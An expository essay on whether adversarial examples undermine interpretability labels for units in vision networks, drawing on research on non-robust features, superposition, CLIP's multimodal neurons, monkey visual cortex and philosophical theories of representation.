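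In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, which includes the activation of a unit. Suppose there are two classes, with $y = 1$ for airplanes and $y = -1$ for everything else. A feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

and it is robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

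Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are the minimum levels of usefulness. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. For example, a feature might average 0.3 for airplanes and −0.3 for everything else. An attacker who can shift it by 1 can lower its average on airplanes to −0.7, which makes it evidence against the correct answer.

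To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave pictures from CIFAR-10 new classes, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it the new class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the results would look like normal pictures with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

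| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for all pictures of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because the visible content of the training pictures suggests the wrong answer in the test. If all dogs are labelled "cat" in training, a network that learns what dogs look like will classify dogs in the test as cats. The network still got 43.7% of the test pictures right, so it must have learned from the alterations. The change that makes one network classify a dog as a cat must contain something that also helps to recognise real cats.

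The results with random classes are weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that the alterations could contain faint traces of robust features, meaning features that withstand attacks. He trained a simple classifier using only robust features. It reached 23.5% on ordinary pictures after training on the version with random classes, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the version with fixed classes. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy gained from training on the fixed-class version.

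Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network can learn to classify normal pictures even when its training set contains only unaltered pictures with wrong labels. He sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison in their reply. A mediocre network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often have green backgrounds, and a second network trained on that label would learn to connect green with frogs. This would help it recognise real frogs only because green does predict frogs. Wallace's result therefore changes the description of the experiment more than its conclusion.

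Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives stronger evidence that some attacks use no predictive pattern. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard attacks (99.6%). But they made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. Training on standard attacks gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while training on the new attacks gave 2.5%. The network trained on the new attacks had mostly learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

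Nakkiran also constructed a task without any fragile patterns in the data. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with some pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand very large changes to the images. But after ResNet-18 learned to reproduce nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. In this case, the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels in the training data.

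Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist, and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the attacks that did not transfer. This seems right, because Nakkiran had to search specifically for attacks that do not fool other networks, whereas standard attacks transferred without being designed to. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" to mean blind spots of one set of weights.

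*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, about how useful the hidden patterns are. Li and colleagues made images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in several ways. Some methods used no class labels, such as training the network to remove noise from images. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's activations to tell the classes apart. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images, the non-robust images retained 64.5% of the normal accuracy when training used class labels, but only 14.1% when the network learned by removing noise. The robust images retained 88.0% with class labels and 86.1% with noise removal.

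Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training and do not capture what the images are about. This makes it harder to think of them as properties of airplanes that humans miss. But the network that contains unit 150 learned from class labels, the setting where these shortcuts work, so the unit could still rely on them.

Hidden patterns may also be closely related to visible content. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The label "dog" would fit a unit that responds to dogs' noses much better than one that responds to an accidental texture in a particular collection of photographs.

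The definition further complicates labels because, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can count as useful and non-robust by combining a robust, useful part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. An "airplane" unit, for example, could respond to the visible airplane in ordinary photographs and also have a useless sensitivity that an attacker can exploit. The experiment with fixed classes rules this out as an explanation of its own results, because an attack on such features would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered pictures would learn nothing that helps on normal ones. But the experiment can't rule it out for any particular unit.

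Ilyas and colleagues argue that when a network's units rely on non-robust features, no explanation of the network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network does. If they are right, the label "airplane" may leave out part of what the unit responds to, even if it is the best label that people can understand.

### Interference between stored features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal network in which each unit fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A network that needs more features than it has units can't do this, but it can use superposition, in which each feature is represented by a direction, a weighted combination of units. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions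 must overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from most images.

Overlap means that reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. Let $h$ be the layer's activations, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is spurious activation from all the other features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions. The same formula applies to a single unit, since a unit is a direction with one non-zero weight.

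Suppose that feature $j$ is absent, and that an ordinary photograph contains five other features at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.05 with feature $j$. They add 0.25 to the reading, which a bias of −0.3 is enough to cancel. An attacker could instead raise 200 other features with the same overlap by 0.1 each. Together they would add 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as feature $j$ would at full strength, and the bias would be too small to cancel it. The summation argument therefore applies to features as well as pixels. The spurious activations then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit the overlaps again.

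Two research teams tested this idea in 2025. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct the features. They varied how often the features were absent, because networks pack in more features when each one is rare. Networks that stored more features per unit were generally more vulnerable to attack, but vulnerability dipped when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

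Changing how rare the features are also changes the data, so this comparison alone can't prove that superposition is the cause. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested whether training networks to resist attacks reduces superposition, using the same kind of data. The resistant networks stored fewer features per unit. In one comparison, the average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a resistant one.

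Gorton and Lewis found an indirect sign of the same effect in ResNet-18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed a layer's activations more accurately for versions of the network that resist attacks, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. But the researchers had no way to control superposition in a real network, and they say they can't measure how much of its vulnerability is due to superposition.

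In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first published in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a bottleneck with fewer numbers than there are classes. Researchers can recalculate the correct answer after every attack without asking a person what the input shows.

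They proved that in such a network, the most effective change for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the network uses to read out the two classes. The attack therefore changes each piece of evidence according to how its direction overlaps with the difference between the classes. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so that the difference is (−1, 1). If an unrelated class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the overlap is 0 and the attack leaves its evidence alone. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for either of the two classes it is about.

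A standard search found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the bottleneck had as many numbers as there were classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. With only two numbers in the bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. This is strong evidence that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, at least in a small network.

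Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a similar bottleneck just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the bottleneck was narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two numbers in the bottleneck and fell to 0.16 with ten.

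However, widening the bottleneck did little to protect these image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% as the bottleneck widened, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that the networks' vulnerability does not come from a lack of capacity. The result also suggests that overlap between the classes at the bottleneck isn't the main cause, although earlier layers could contain superposition that the experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say that other weaknesses may matter more in some networks. Neither team attacked a labeled hidden unit, so the claim that interference makes an "airplane" unit misfire is still an inference.

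### Two meanings of "unrelated to image content"

If an invisible change can switch on an "airplane" unit, the unit's activation may seem unrelated to image content. This could mean that the activation doesn't depend on anything a person sees, or that it doesn't depend on anything relevant in the image.

A unit that responds to non-robust features is still following the content of the image, but a part of it that people don't see. For example, an attacker might make the unit fire by adding a faint texture typical of airplanes to a photograph of a dog.

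With interference, an attacker might make the airplane unit fire by slightly raising 200 features that have nothing to do with airplanes. The unit would fire only because of how the network happens to store those features. In this case, the label could be more reliable on ordinary photographs, because the 200 features would hardly ever occur together without an attacker and the unit could still respond mainly to visible airplanes.

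The retraining experiment suggests a way to tell these cases apart. Researchers could alter images of other things until the images activate the "airplane" unit, label them "airplane", and train a new network on them. If the new network recognises real airplanes, the alterations probably contained a predictive pattern. If it learns nothing useful, as with Nakkiran's attacks, the alterations probably exploited a quirk of the original network. But success would not be conclusive, since Gorton and Lewis argue that interference could also produce it, because the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

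Transfer between networks is weaker evidence still, because attacks that exploit interference can transfer too. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks separately on data with independent classes, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to occur together in the data, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way and 98% of attacks transferred.

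A more informative test would be to remove the hidden pattern from ordinary photographs of airplanes, leaving the airplanes visible, and measure the unit's activation. If it drops sharply, the pattern is part of what the unit normally detects. If it stays about the same, the unit is sensitive to the pattern but doesn't depend on it, which would point to interference or a bug. The most direct test for interference is to remove the overlaps and see whether the attack still works. Stevinson and colleagues could do this in their small networks by widening the bottleneck, but no comparable method is available yet for a unit like 150, whose layer may contain many unknown features.

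## What a label claims, and whether misfiring refutes it

According to step 3 of the argument, a unit that detects X should follow the presence of X. Whether a misfire matters therefore depends on what someone means by "this unit detects birds". Write $F$ for "the unit fires on this image" and $B$ for "this image shows a bird". People could mean at least four things:

- Correlation: in a given set of images, the unit fires more often when there is a bird, so $P(F \mid B) > P(F \mid \text{not } B)$.
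- Ordinary accuracy: on ordinary photographs, $F$ is true whenever $B$ is true, and only then.
- Strict accuracy: the same holds for every possible image, including images that an attacker computes.
- Use: the network uses the unit as its sign of a bird, so later layers treat the image as showing a bird when the unit fires.

Strict accuracy is a claim about every possible image, so a single adversarial example refutes it. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, small changes moved the average ResNet-50 unit by more than ten standard deviations, so strict accuracy is probably false for nearly every unit in an ordinary network. But none of the labelling methods described so far tests for it, because they all measure a unit on a limited set of images.

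Misfiring on attacked images doesn't refute the claim that a unit's activity correlates with its label. Unit 150, the "airplane" unit, is fairly good at picking out airplanes in unaltered photographs, whatever it does on attacked ones. Misfiring also doesn't refute the claim that a label is accurate on ordinary photographs, to the extent that the claim was already true. Unit 150 makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, so for this unit the claim needs a qualification such as "usually". An attack can still point to possible mistakes on ordinary photographs. If a bird unit responds to a hidden texture that usually comes with birds, some ordinary photographs may contain the texture without a bird, but finding them requires searching ordinary photographs rather than computing more attacks.

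An attack can even support the claim that later layers use a unit. When other objects activated unit 147, the bird-head unit, the network mostly misclassified them as birds. This is weak evidence, because the attack also changed many other units. Changing a unit directly is a better test. For example, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing certain neurons in an image-captioning model can remove concepts from the captions.

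### A detector can be wrong

A smoke alarm set off by shower steam is still a smoke alarm. Calling this a false alarm makes sense only because the device is there to detect smoke. Similarly, a unit that fires on an attacked photograph of a dog could be a bird detector making a mistake. If so, the misfire doesn't refute the label, and step 3 is too strict.

Many philosophers think that something can represent a thing only if it could also misrepresent it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The thought is mistaken because it is about a cat. If it were about "a cat or some crumpled paper", it would be correct.

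However, the comparison with the smoke alarm has a weakness. People built and installed the alarm to warn of smoke, which settles what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its height depends on both temperature and air pressure, so whether the tube serves as a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on how people use it.

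A researcher could likewise use unit 150 as an airplane detector and count every other response as an error, but that would only describe how the researcher uses the unit. A label is supposed to describe what the unit does in the network, where nobody assigned it to detect airplanes.

### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory of meaning, a signal means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's work, points out two immediate problems with it. Some things that are not cats cause the signal for "cat", and some cats fail to cause it. Adversarial attacks on units produce both kinds of failure.

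The false alarms raise the disjunction problem. If an attacked photograph of a dog activates the bird unit, the crude theory implies that the unit means "bird or this pattern", and that its response was therefore correct. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so on this theory the unit can never be wrong. Anyone who calls the unit a mistaken bird detector needs a reason to exclude the pattern from what it detects.

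Statistics from ordinary photographs can't supply that reason. If the attacker's pattern never occurs in the test photographs, "bird" and "bird or this pattern" apply to exactly the same places, so network dissection gives both labels the same score:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,\,\text{bird}} = \mathrm{IoU}_{u,\,\text{bird or pattern}}$$

Theories based only on probabilities face the related problem of explaining why a signal means a distant object, such as a bird, rather than something nearer in the causal chain, such as the bird's image on the retina. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them, and call solving both problems at once "the hard problem".

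### Four ways to leave the pattern out

Philosophers developed their answers to explain what thoughts are about. But the answers rely on causes and functions, and a trained unit has both, so one can apply the answers to it too.

One answer is that a signal stands only for what causes it under normal conditions. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad year might leave no ring. Hallucinogens and brain electrodes are abnormal causes of thoughts about dogs, and a pattern computed by an attacker seems an equally abnormal cause of a unit's firing. If "normal" means photographs like those in the training set, the misfires of unit 147 count as errors.

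But it's hard to say what makes conditions normal. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, argued that statistics can't settle it. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a red face, which could signal sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. Fodor also asked why a signal should keep its normal meaning when conditions are abnormal. Someone could instead say that the unit means "bird" on ordinary photographs and "bird or this pattern" on attacked ones.

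Even under normal conditions, a bird in a photograph can affect the unit only through the pixels, and ordinary photographs of birds may contain the hidden texture. If the unit relies on that texture, the texture is a cause under normal conditions too. The appeal to normal conditions therefore works better when an attack exploits interference between features than when it exploits a non-robust feature.

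Fred Dretske answers that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. A doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it, and stops doing so if squirrels learn to ring it too. A signal can be wrong only if it has the function of indicating something even when it fails to. Dretske thought that learning could create this function. In the philosopher Stich's summary, conditioning makes an internal state cause a behaviour because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. This account seems to suit neural networks, since training adjusts a unit's weights according to how well they help the network predict the class.

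Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends and mistakes become possible. This objection doesn't apply to a network whose training stops at a known step and whose weights then stay fixed. He also objected that a fox appearing during the lessons would have triggered the learner's signal for "dog", so the learner may equally have learned "dog or fox". In the same way, an attacked photograph of a dog shown near the end of training would have activated the bird unit.

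One could reply that training would have corrected the unit, because the photograph's label was "dog". Fodor would not allow this reply in a theory of thought, since it relies on a teacher who already knows what things mean. That reliance is less of a problem for a network, whose training labels did come from people. But the reply works only when those labels include the concept. Unit 147's network was trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, while Unit 150's was trained on the names of scenes, without labels for which photographs showed airplanes.

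Dretske himself worried about bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down towards mud without oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held above them leads them upwards to their death. This looks like a mistake about where the mud is, but one could also say that the bacteria correctly detected magnetic north. Dretske replied that a creature can represent something distant if it can keep learning new ways to recognise it, because no fixed list of nearer causes would then cover all those ways. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, which completes the list. Fixing a network's weights at the end of training answers another objection to Dretske but makes this one worse, because the network stops learning while it's still in use.

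Fodor's own answer is that some causes of a signal depend on others. Foxes set off a person's signal for "dog" only because dogs do, but dogs would still set it off if foxes didn't, so the signal means "dog". For the bird unit to mean "bird" in the same way, the attacker's pattern would have to activate it only because birds do.

There is little reason to expect this dependence if the attack works through interference, since the pattern activates the unit by combining features unrelated to birds. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a similar case against Fodor, in which an electrode triggers a brain signal directly. If the attack uses a non-robust feature, the dependence could even run the wrong way. If birds activate the unit only because photographs of them contain a certain texture, the unit means the texture by Fodor's rule. If beaks, feathers and texture can each activate the unit independently,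 no single cause is fundamental, and the rule may give the unit no meaning.

The last answer, held by Millikan, is that a signal's meaning depends on what happens after it, in the system that uses it. She called this system the consumer. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but this behaviour fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the frog's signal means "food". *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees after a leopard call and look up after an eagle call, and each call means the situation in which that response would help them survive.

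A unit's consumers are the later layers. During training, raising the bird scores when unit 147 fired reduced the network's errors only if the image was labeled "bird". A photograph of a dog with a hidden bird pattern would still be labeled "dog", so raising the bird scores would have been wrong. This gives a principled reason to call unit 147 a bird detector and its misfires mistakes. Of the four answers, this one most strongly supports the comparison with the smoke alarm.

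But it can also undermine a good label. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy seeing red and climb hills every morning to find it. The trait spreads only because it keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their signal for red means "fewer predators here", even though the kimu may know nothing about predators. Unit 150 could have the same problem. The layers after it had to recognise scenes such as hangars and runways, so on Millikan's theory it might mean "airfield", and firing at an empty hangar would be correct.

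The meaning can also become too specific. Food doesn't benefit a frog if the food is infected or a crow is nearby, so perhaps the frog's signal means "uninfected food with no crow around". Similarly, a bird unit might mean "a bird, with no stronger evidence for another class".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on any solution. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, adds that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have difficulty with signals that are wrong in the same way every time, as experiences of colour would be if objects had no colours. Misfiring alone therefore doesn't refute a label. But calling the misfire a mistake also requires evidence about how the unit came to respond to the pattern and how later layers use it.

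### Patterns that may be artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that an attacker's pattern, often described as either noise or a real feature of the image that humans miss, could instead be an artefact introduced by the processing itself. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, contains useful information about where the light comes from, but it is not in the scene itself, and its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

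Artefacts can predict things very well. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine as he cycled, and he had these migraines nowhere else in the country. The jagged shapes he saw were perfect evidence that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but they were not features of the forest. Similarly, a pattern could help a network recognise birds without being a property of birds.

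This possibility limits what we can conclude from the retraining experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, because a predictive pattern may still be an artefact. If it is, the label "bird" could still correctly name what the unit detects in the world, and the misfire would be an error like mistaking a lens flare for a lamp.

Buckner allows that a pattern people can't see may be real rather than an artefact. Some birds' plumage looks dull to humans but strikingly colourful to animals with a fourth type of colour receptor, and those colours are real. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on a person's purpose. Lens flares are usually artefacts, but the director of a *Star Trek* film in which one fan counted 721 of them wanted them there. For labels, this means a hidden pattern might be irrelevant to someone studying how a network recognises birds but essential to someone predicting how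 it will behave under attack.

To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends finding out which design choices produce them and checking whether a feature appears with several methods. Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they compared training with and without class labels. Their results make it more likely that hidden patterns are artefacts of one type of training, although they don't show this for every pattern.

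Buckner also suggests testing whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. Treating his migraine would not have changed the forest. He accepts that this test may be too strict for some sciences. It also seems hard to apply to photographs, where changing the pixels that show a beak doesn't change the bird either.

### Units that respond to written words

Some units in CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits an image, give a less artificial example of the disjunction problem than "bird or this pattern", because a broader label fits them more naturally. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a Spider-Man unit that responds to photographs of a person in the costume, to comics and drawings, and to an image of the written word "spider". They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units from one layer to be interpretable.

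This makes CLIP easy to fool with a pen. OpenAI, which built the model, reports that a "finance" unit responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by printing a word eight times on each one:

| Text on the photograph | Class the attack aimed for | Success rate |
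|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These attacks don't fit the four-step argument, because the writing visibly changes the content. They still show that whether a response counts as an error depends on the label. The finance unit's response to dollar signs is a false alarm if the unit is labeled "piggy bank", but correct if the same unit is labeled "finance".

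Dretske's theory supports the broader label here. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and both a piggy bank and a dollar sign are good evidence that a caption will be about money. Goh and colleagues also prefer to think of such units as responding to a topic. A unit for Donald Trump, for example, also responds, though more weakly, to his vice president, Mike Pence. They warn that the name "concept neurons" could encourage people to read too much into these units.

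But widening a label until it covers every response isn't always reasonable. Goh and colleagues also found a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These have little in common except their spelling, so a list describes the unit better than any single concept. A list that included every pattern an attacker could compute would be endless, and so unusable as a label.

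The wrong answer may also be due more to the question than to the unit. In Goh and colleagues' paper, CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper saying "iPod" is taped to it. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, cautions in the *Alignment Newsletter* against concluding that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. The test forces CLIP to choose a single class for a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod". He later reported that such errors are much less common when the options are better worded. A unit that responds to the word could therefore be working properly even when the final answer is wrong.

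This defence doesn't cover invisible changes. Shah also describes a test in which Stanislav Fort wrote the correct class on every CIFAR-10 test picture, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. An invisible change to the pixels could still make CLIP give a wrong answer, and adding a new copy of the correct word could restore the right one. Fort measured CLIP's answers, not its units, so it is unclear whether the pixel changes and the words acted on the same units.

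### The same problem in a monkey's brain

Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's units to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as the actor Halle Berry. Feucht and Bau are wary of the comparison, partly because one of the researchers who reported those neurons now doubts that line of work. Guo and colleagues provide a better test, because they measured how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to adversarial images.

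Guo and colleagues found which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories produced the strongest and weakest responses at each recording site. One site responded least to dogs. A change of size 2.5 to a photograph of a dog raised the site's response to the level of its preferred category, and the photograph still showed a dog. All the recorded sites were sensitive to such changes, and for most starting images a small change was effective.

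Monkeys recognise objects very well even though these sites misfire. This is a good reason not to require strict accuracy for detection, but a weaker reason to keep the label on any single site or unit. Neuroscientists had stopped treating single neurons in this area as pure detectors of one category, but they still relied on the order of a neuron's preferences. Guo and colleagues found that small changes to an image could overturn that order too.

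They offer two explanations for how fragile neurons could support reliable vision. One is that monkeys' vision is less reliable than it seems, and that a similar attack on their behaviour would succeed. The other is that the brain corrects the neurons' errors, either by combining many neurons or in a later area. If the second explanation is right, the brain as a whole detects dogs but uses no single site as its sign of a dog, so the claim about use would be false for single sites. The same could be true of units in an artificial network.

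### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single units

Freiesleben reaches a similar conclusion about artificial networks, mostly without relying on attacks. He holds that part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and the network should no longer be able to solve common addition problems without it. These conditions roughly combine ordinary accuracy with use. Freiesleben accepts that representation is usually approximate, so a part could still meet them despite a few misfires.

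He thinks single units usually do badly on both. He cites the low overlap scores in *Network Dissection* and notes that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, pass even the 4% cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Removing units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

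Freiesleben also cites experiments in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed, during training, how selectively units respond to particular classes. Reducing this selectivity could improve a network's accuracy, and increasing it lowered accuracy. A network therefore doesn't need highly selective units to perform well. But the experiments don't show what a given unit does in a network that has such units.

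Freiesleben instead uses adversarial examples as evidence that networks rely partly on concepts that people don't use, and that they weigh these concepts wrongly. If an adversarially altered picture of a panda contains a texture typical of gibbons, the panda's shape should still outweigh it. On this view, a unit could respond correctly to the texture while the network gives it too much weight and misclassifies the picture. He believes networks learn some human concepts but probably don't store them in single units.

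The evidence on removal is the most important part of Freiesleben's case because it tests whether the network uses the unit. He infers from it that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in ResNet would probably reduce the network's ability to recognise airplanes only slightly. That doesn't follow if the units duplicate one another. Removing one would then do little because the other 36 still carry the signal, but removing all 37 could do much more damage. The label "airplane" might then be right for the group, and each unit would be one of many signs of an airplane that the network uses.

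## What top-scoring and optimised images leave out

Many labels come from looking at a unit's top-scoring or optimised images, but people can only name what they see. If a faint texture in photographs of birds also drives a "bird head" unit, it won't appear in the label. The usual methods for optimising an image are also designed to remove fine patterns.

### How to make an optimised image

An optimised image usually starts as random noise. A program runs it through the network, uses the gradient to move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for one step:

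$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. The search may end at a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

Optimising an image to activate a neuron is almost the same procedure as an adversarial attack, except that it starts from noise instead of a photograph and doesn't limit the size of the change.

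*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that optimisation can separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely tends to occur with it. Suppose nearly every photograph that activates an "airplane" unit includes blue sky. We can't tell from the photographs whether the unit would fire without the sky, but an optimised image of a wing on a pink background would suggest that it would.

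Without constraints, however, the search produces noise full of fine patterns that look like nonsense to a person but activate the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues found that some of what the unit detects tends to appear if the search runs long enough, but the fine patterns still dominate. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be layers that shrink the grid of activations by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. Such layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which each step of the search adds to the image.

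To get recognisable pictures, researchers add constraints, and Olah and colleagues distinguish three main kinds:

- Penalties on fine detail: the program subtracts points for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. This suppresses noise, but also real edges.
- Random transformations: the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step, so a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions gains little.
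- Learned image models: the program searches only among images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can produce or considers likely. The results look most like photographs, but it's hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a search with a penalty as maximising

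$$a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the penalty for image $x$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose a noise image has an activation of 30 and a penalty of 100, while a picture of a bird's head has an activation of 12 and a penalty of 5. With $\lambda = 0$, the noise wins by 30 to 12. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the noise scores 30 − 30 = 0 and the bird's head scores 12 − 1.5 = 10.5. The unit is the same in both cases, but the researcher would see noise in one and a bird in the other. The picture therefore reflects the constraint as well as the unit.

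### What the constraints remove

Olah and colleagues defend constraints on optimised images because fine patterns activate units in ways "that don't occur in real life". If so, removing those patterns shows what the unit does in practice. A unit could accurately detect birds in photographs regardless of how it responds to patterns that no photograph contains.

A more sceptical essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust the method as well as the image. They try a constraint and keep it if the pictures become easier to understand. This steers the results away from what activates the units most and towards what people can recognise. The essay compares this to running many statistical analyses on the same data and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Such exploration can suggest what a unit does, but it can't test whether units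 learn features that people understand, because researchers chose the constraints to make the pictures understandable.

The disagreement depends on whether the fine patterns also help to activate the unit on ordinary photographs. The essay cites Ilyas and colleagues as a reason not to rule this out, and their retraining experiment did show that networks can learn useful patterns that people don't see. But the patterns in an unconstrained optimised image are extreme and may have little to do with anything in a photograph. The cleaned-up picture can't show whether the unit relies on a fine pattern, because the constraint removes the pattern either way.

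Some of the noise may also come from how the program calculates each step. A ReLU blocks every negative sum, so no gradient passes through a blocked unit, even if its sum is only just below zero. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one when tracing a class score back to the pixels, which left the network's answers unchanged. In ten steps, without any penalty on fine detail, their method added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostriches. With the same settings on ResNet-50, the ordinary gradient mostly added noise.

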